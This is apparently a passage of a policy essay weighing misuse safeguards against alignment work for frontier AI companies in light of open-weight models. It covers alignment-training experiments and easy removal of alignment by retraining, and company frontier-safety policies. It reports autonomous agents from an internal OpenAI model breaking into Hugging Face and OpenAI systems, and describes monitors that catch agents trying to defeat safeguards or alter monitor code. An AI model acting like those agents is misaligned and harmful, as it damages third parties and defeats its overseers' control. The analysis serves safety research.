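The formula also suggests that the effort could go toward open-weight models instead. With c at 20% and o at 50%, eliminating the risk from open-weight models would lower the total risk by 40 percentage points, four times as much as eliminating the risk from closed ones. But a company that builds closed models has much less influence over open-weight models, so it might still do more good by working on its own models.

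### Does the danger come first from the frontier?

One answer to the objection is that o is small because the most dangerous systems appear first inside the leading companies. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, whereas an open-weight model running on someone's home computer has no route into a company that is training the next frontier model.

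How well this answers the objection depends on why a misaligned system is dangerous. If it is dangerous because it can outmatch everyone else, including other AI systems, then the first such system matters most, and a similar model six months later will face stronger opponents. If it is dangerous because it has reached a fixed ability level, such as being able to design a pandemic virus, then an open-weight model will reach that level too, and the symmetry objection is much stronger.

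Greenblatt's post names two abilities that he thinks would probably make publishing a model's weights harmful. One is speeding up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. The other is surviving and copying itself without human help. In June 2025, he guessed that large companies and governments probably wouldn't want to publish models this capable. That guess looks less safe now that Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that came close to the frontier, less than two weeks after opening it to customers. The model may not have either ability, but Moonshot evidently doesn't see being near the frontier as a reason to delay publishing weights.

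### A head start for aligned systems

Alexander's own reply to the objection is that closed models are about six months ahead. If they are aligned and open-weight models are dangerous, he argues, the closed models will have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. He expects defenders to keep the advantage after that.

This is a version of the lead-time reply in which AI systems do much of the preparation. Project Glasswing is a reason for caution, because Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them. More capable systems might also write the fixes, but people would still have to decide whether to trust and install them.

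Daniel Kokotajlo goes further. He thinks that even if terrorists made some form of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), an army of superintelligences would know how to stop it or limit the damage. His picture relies on surveillance, which *AI Researchers and Executives* says would also face a political obstacle, because no country could impose it worldwide on its own. The post notes that reviving talks was the first step in a recent proposal for cooperation between the United States and China.

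A companion post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI*, also questions whether the frontier will be far enough ahead. It quotes a prediction that open models would fall much further behind because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, but says the gap seemed to be closing. The 2026 measurements don't settle whether the gap is narrowing, but they don't show open models falling far behind.

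The head start is useful only if the closed models are aligned, and Alexander says that nobody knows how to align AI. If he is right, dangerous open-weight models are a reason to do more alignment work, because people will need trustworthy AI to defend against them. Aligning closed models would then lower o as well as c. Suppose that it cuts c from 20% to zero and o from 50% to 30%. The total risk would fall from 60% to 30%, a drop of 30 percentage points, compared with 10 if o stayed at 50%.

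### What computing power prevents

Another reply is that a downloaded model does little without a lot of computing power. Alexander recalls that in 2016 he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to make its work open. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could copy and use to become their own frontier lab. Instead, people can use an open-weight model but can't improve on it, which he finds less frightening.

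AI agents are starting to change this. The benchmark PostTrainBench measures how much an AI system can improve an open-weight model by training it further. In August, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Locus, a research system from the startup Intology, had set a record of 44.7%. Locus also beat the human baseline, but only with huge amounts of computing power. So the expertise needed to improve a model is becoming easier to automate, but hardware remains a barrier.

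That barrier makes it hard for a small group to turn an open-weight model into one more powerful than frontier models. It does much less to prevent them from making an existing model misaligned, because removing a model's trained restraints takes far less compute than making it more capable. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gives the example of North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model but might be able to retrain one on a large scale.

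Scale matters for autonomous misbehaviour as well. The Hugging Face attack grew out of an experiment with tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. A hobbyist couldn't accidentally pay for that much computation, but a large company running an open-weight model could.

### Alignment methods in open-weight models

The developers of open-weight models could also reduce the danger by adopting published alignment methods. This is more promising than adding refusals, because fewer people have a reason to undo alignment. Criminals want a model that helps with crimes, but very few people want one that deceives them or seeks power for itself. Alignment would therefore have to withstand careless retraining more often than deliberate attack.

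#### Changing what a model reads about AI

One candidate is adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's early training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One version learned from ordinary text, and another from text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one version and badly for the other.

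The researchers then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, a model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

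| Training text | First set of questions | Second set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the second set suggests that the model learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. The improvement also lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

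Training on the extra documents also did little harm to general ability, lowering the models' average score across seven tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues have published their models and data, so an open-weight developer could start from those. But choosing between two written options is far easier than behaving well over days of independent work, and models this small can't work independently for that long.

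#### How easily later training overrides it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on larger models and found that its effects were easy to undo. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on 190 million tokens of text about following a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

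When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, and repeated the experiment. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so someone who tested it only by asking questions would not have noticed the change.

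The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Baines and colleagues included examples in later training that contradicted what the model had already learned, while Tice and colleagues did not. Tice and colleagues also found that their method did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. An open-weight model could therefore lose its alignment when a well-meaning user trains it on a dataset with a few bad examples.

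The type of later training also matters. In a separate test, Baines and colleagues found that text about the charter made a model follow it 34% more often when the later training consisted of examples to imitate, but only 8% more often when that training was a form of reinforcement learning. Modern developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, so this is a problem for closed models too. Baines and colleagues caution that the leading companies may use better versions of the method.

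Alignment may last longer if developers also build it into reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model after replacing 5% of its usual training material with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 independent tests. It also stayed better aligned when the researchers then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. People might retrain an open-weight model in a similar way after its release. The researchers say they need more work to identify what caused the improvement.

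#### Automated alignment research

Developers with few alignment researchers may soon be able to use AI for some of their alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. The agents worked on open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again.

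For all ten problems, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and it worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers asked 28 people with AI safety experience for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven after an average of 6.4 hours, though they had many attempts and the people had only one.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. A company that can train a model like GLM-5.3 can easily afford this. But the company might not consider the work a priority, since the risk management framework that Z.ai co-wrote leaves out loss of control.

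The results also suggest that, for problems researchers can already measure, a closed company might help alignment more by adding computing power than by transferring people from the safeguards team. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. In another experiment, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released.

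The hardest problems may not be like this. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures might appear only when agents work for days, as at Hugging Face, and that each attempt to fix them could require many long runs. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If half an hour of training can make a small model more honest, a similar amount could probably make it less honest. *The Open-Weight Problem* claims only that alignment built in during early training might be harder, though not impossible, to remove.

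### Open weights as research material

All of these experiments except OpenAI's relied mainly on models whose weights the researchers could download or had trained themselves. This is the basis of an argument that open-weight models reduce the risk of losing control of AI by letting people outside the leading companies study alignment.

Greenblatt made the argument in a 2025 post, even though he estimated that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He estimated that publishing them would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. He attributes 30 million deaths to COVID-19, so an increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. His total therefore implies either an increase of about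 0.3 points or a deadlier pandemic. He described the estimate as quite uncertain.

Even so, he thought the benefits probably outweighed the deaths, because he considered AI takeover a much larger danger. Outside researchers who have the weights can retrain a model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine its internal workings. Published models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He did not campaign for their release, because the benefit was uncertain and the deaths would be certain enough to count as a "large tax in blood".

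One commenter replied that he had overestimated how much safety researchers use large models, since they had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and mostly worked with models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which become dangerous later than large ones. Developers could also remove biology from a small model's training data without losing many customers, because customers prefer large models anyway. Someone replied that researchers did use a model with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones, but that it was quite uncertain how much the largest would matter.

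The studies from 2026 mostly support the commenter. Tice and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues mostly used smaller ones, but also tried models with 32 and 72 billion. Baines and colleagues' largest model had about 110 billion, less than 4% of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers are moving to larger models, as the answer predicted, but these are still much smaller than the largest available.

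Small models are poorly suited to studying what happened at Hugging Face, where agents spent days coordinating a complicated attack. A large open-weight model might let outsiders reproduce behaviour like this without a company's permission. The METR investigators could not run the model that led the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They depended on OpenAI for the records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

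Greenblatt wrote that open-weight models would be much less valuable for safety if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed ones. A company could give alignment researchers that access without also giving the model to attackers.

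## Expert estimates and company policies on where effort should go

Greenblatt thought the benefits of open-weight models could outweigh about 100,000 expected deaths a year from bioterrorism because he expected AI takeover to kill far more people. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30% and estimates that takeover and other causes will kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged over the possible outcomes. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion deaths, which bioterrorism would take 16,000 years to cause at the rate he expected.

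On these figures, research that lowered the expected death toll from AI takeover by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of deaths from open-weight models. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the takeover estimate, which is a personal judgement. Open-weight bioterrorism would be the bigger danger over ten years only if the chance of AI killing everyone were below about 1 in 8,000.

The bioterrorism estimate is no easier to check. It implies a rise of about 0.33 percentage points in the yearly chance of a COVID-sized pandemic, or a smaller rise if some pandemics are deadlier. Greenblatt expects much of the harm to come from rare, extreme events. If nine pandemics in ten killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 730 million, the average would be 100 million, and a rise of 0.1 points would match the estimate. He also thinks one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

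As he understands it, experts in the field make similar estimates, though one commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Experience won't soon show which estimate is right, because even if the true increase were 0.33 percentage points, about 299 years in 300 would pass without an extra pandemic.

Greenblatt compares open release with a world in which only closed models have this ability and good safeguards protect them. His estimate of 100,000 deaths therefore also implies that those safeguards could save roughly 100,000 lives at most at this level of capability, and most of that benefit is lost with open release. Yet he lists strong safeguards on closed models among the measures that "easily pay for themselves", although he wasn't sure that the classifiers of mid-2025 reduced the risk enough.

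The two views are compatible. Greenblatt values a life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. If closed models' safeguards still prevented 1% of this harm after an open release, they would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year. That easily justifies paying for them, but an additional researcher might still save more lives by working on something else.

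One candidate from Greenblatt's own list is removing virology data from open-weight models or making them unlearn it, which he guesses might cut their risk by a factor of two or three. By his figures, that would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year, compared with 1,000 for safeguards that prevent 1% of the deaths. But a company that makes closed models can't filter another developer's training data.

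### Which danger deserves priority

Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch also ranks misalignment and theft of model weights above misuse through a service, but he places more emphasis on how hard each problem is. He thinks misuse through a service is much easier to prevent than misalignment or theft by states, and that companies are much less prepared for the harder problems. A hard problem deserves more people only if they can make progress on it. The experiments with automated alignment researchers suggest they can, at least on failures that are easy to measure.

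Scott Alexander argues that AI misuse will give a warning and AI takeover may not. *Open Questions On Open Weights* supports the claim about misuse with the history of bioterrorism. The median attack by a non-state group killed nobody, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale up. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which is his answer to the worry that they might become a thousand times deadlier before anyone tries a small one. He also thinks hacking would alarm governments in any case.

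The history is weaker evidence than it looks because, on Greenblatt's estimate, nearly all the deaths come from very rare pandemics, so most attacks could kill nobody while the average death toll stayed enormous. More frequent attempts make an early failure more likely, which helps Alexander's case, but they also raise the chance of an early success. His advice is also about political effort. Companies can put safeguards on their own services without a political campaign, so later government reaction is a weaker reason to neglect those safeguards.

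The main argument for putting misuse first is that biology favours attackers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who started his career as a biologist, worries in a July 2026 company statement that capable models could let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. The danger is also closer, because developers already say their models might help novices, whereas an AI takeover would probably need more capable systems.

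Amodei doesn't draw that conclusion. His main concern is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He ranks misuse and serious alignment problems joint second. If experts share Greenblatt's estimate for bioterrorism, people who rank misuse above misalignment probably disagree with him mainly about the chance of takeover, or about how much another alignment researcher could reduce it.

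#### The July 2026 open letter

Amodei was responding to a dispute over an open letter in which technology companies urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Kimi K3 had just come close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, and Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

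Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little against misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

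Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips needed to run downloaded models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Alexander found Anthropic's position ambiguous, because Amodei praised open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" while the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

By signing, OpenAI and Google asked the government to leave alone the open-weight models that take away much of the value of their own safeguards. Amodei's testing proposal could preserve some of that value by delaying dangerous open releases, but he says it would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation to prevent AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

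### Rules that depend on rivals

The argument about substitution already appears in company policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles severe risks, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It notes that another developer might release an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". In that case, OpenAI may change the level of safeguards it requires in the same field. The framework sets these conditions:

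- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a model.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI announced it. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it hardly limits OpenAI when the rival model is open-weight. Users can switch off every filter on a model they download, so almost any working filter on OpenAI's service would be more protective.

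The limit on overall risk matters more. In the fixed-capability example, once open-weight models catch up, attackers cause 92 units of harm a month with safeguards on closed models and 100 without them. Dropping the safeguards would increase the harm by about 9%. The framework doesn't define a meaningful increase, so OpenAI would have to decide whether 9% is too much.

There is already a case for using the clause in cybersecurity. A model can reach the framework's "High" level by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox fixes into working attacks, and the model's developer can no longer control who uses it.

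But OpenAI has made its requirements stricter. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced stronger monitoring, isolation and evidence of alignment. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as its first model to reach the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards for it. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the rival clause, and using it secretly would break its own conditions.

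The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company was still working on a framework for its new training practices in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

#### Anthropic's policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's models acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3 (2026) drops that promise, arguing that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

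Anthropic's main misuse safeguards are in the first group. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, the company says it will "maintain or improve" its existing protections. These include classifiers, checks on trusted users who get exemptions, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore still has to do this work after a new open-weight model comes out. Attackers keep finding new methods, so the company needs people even to keep the protections as strong as they are now.

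Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in developing a "highly capable" model | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
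| One rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

All three are promises to do more for safety. A careless developer of open-weight models doesn't trigger any of them. But if its model counted as highly capable, the developer could prevent the second promise from taking effect, because that promise applies only if every rival with a highly capable model has a strong safety argument.

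If the industry as a whole poses a high risk, the policy still lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models would be dangerous anyway. Anthropic then has to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic could release a more dangerous model this way, but its promise to maintain the misuse safeguards would still apply.

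It is less clear whether Anthropic has applied any of the rival-dependent rules. The July text says the race it describes "has not yet arisen". The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's August Risk Report discusses both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add to what other developers have done. That discussion does not show that Anthropic relied on added risk to justify a release.

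The commitments about highly capable models became more relevant in November. The policy defines these as models that cross a threshold for automating AI research, such as doubling the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic said in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

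On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic had promised to do something similar if it were clearly ahead. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, and the policy also allows such caution in other situations. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

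### Reasons that don't depend on harm averted

A company might keep its safeguards even if it believed every attacker it blocked would immediately switch to another model. The simplest reason is that it is responsible for its own product. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could support biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Some of those users may have moved to open-weight models, but few people would think Anthropic should have kept helping them.

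This is a stronger reason to have safeguards than to improve them. A company that takes reasonable care has largely met its responsibility, so further research on classifiers has to be justified by what it achieves. A company is also responsible for harm that its models do without being asked. OpenAI was arguably more responsible for the Hugging Face break-in than it would be for a crime that a customer committed with its models, because no customer shared the blame for the break-in.

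Reasonable care also means having safeguards on every route to the model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, often without screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic had in mind. To close this gap, Anthropic needed to run its existing classifiers everywhere, which is mostly engineering and management work, rather than build a better one.

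The law gives companies another reason to keep their safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. A company's legal duties don't automatically shrink when a rival publishes a model's weights, so OpenAI might still have to satisfy regulators even if it used its own rival clause.

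Legal duties also require some work on misalignment. OpenAI applies the governance framework to models it has released, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get around human oversight. The law can therefore set minimums for both misuse safeguards and alignment work, but it doesn't determine where a company should assign researchers beyond those minimums.

Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices help a company recruit, and rivals then copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He is describing his own company's strategy, so this isn't independent evidence that it works. If it does work, it applies equally to alignment, since a company could become known for publishing good alignment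 research.

Some safeguards also protect paying customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that some misuse involves credentials stolen from businesses, and that the company can't easily detect this misuse without monitoring traffic. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. If customers value this protection, the company can fund it as part of the product instead of taking money from alignment research.

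#### Practice for harder problems

Work on today's safeguards may also prepare a company for more capable attackers. Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, hoping this would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early.

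Practice is only as valuable as the work it prepares for, and a state that couldn't jailbreak Claude could use an open-weight model instead.

Building misuse safeguards also gives a company practice at controlling misaligned models. Open-weight releases don't remove this benefit, because the company has to catch its own misbehaving agents whatever other developers publish. But the skills carry over only partly, because a jailbreaker usually sees a classifier through its refusals, whereas an agent that helps run the company's systems might be able to read or change the monitor's code.

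### How much of the effort can move

OpenAI's 2025 framework lists separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. The two lists overlap in some places and differ in others:

| Type of work | Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Catch people seeking dangerous help | Catch harmful actions by the model |
| Training | Make refusals withstand jailbreaks | Make the model follow human values and instructions |
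| Limits on access | Admit only trusted users | Restrict which systems the model can reach |

Monitoring is the part of alignment work that has the most in common with misuse safeguards. In OpenAI's new system for watching its own models, small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. People who build misuse classifiers already know how to do much of this work, including reducing false alarms.

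Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes similar tools in its section on misalignment: monitoring of internal use, isolated environments and classifiers that block actions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped misuse with misalignment as dangers to guard against when customers use the company's models. Some staff and software therefore guard against both, so a company that cut its classifier team to pay for alignment could weaken its defences against misaligned models.

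Other work doesn't transfer as easily. Someone who checks customers' identities or investigates criminal accounts may have little to contribute to training a more honest model. Biologists who decide which questions a classifier should block could test whether a model hides its biological knowledge, but a company would need few people for that. Research on what a model learns in early training also does little to help verify customers' identities.

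Computing power is easier to reassign than people, since a chip that runs a misuse classifier can also run an alignment experiment. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But moving effort from misuse to misalignment might free little computing power if OpenAI used similar monitoring for both.

Experienced employees lose some of the value of their expertise when they change fields. On the earlier fixed-capability figures, the next safeguards researcher averts about two thirds as much harm as the next alignment researcher. An experienced safeguards researcher should therefore move to alignment only if they would be more than two thirds as productive there as that next alignment researcher. With a moving frontier and a hazard that doubles every 24 months, this threshold falls to 40%. A new recruit with no experience in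 either field has no expertise to lose, so the argument for favoring alignment applies more strongly to hiring than to transfers.

Outsiders can't easily tell how companies divide their staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the team still exists.

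OpenAI put more resources into alignment, monitoring and security that summer, mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability. These changes slowed the development of new models. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. When it moved work to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment research first. It says the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company can therefore do more alignment work by taking resources from making its models more capable, while leaving its misuse safeguards as they are.
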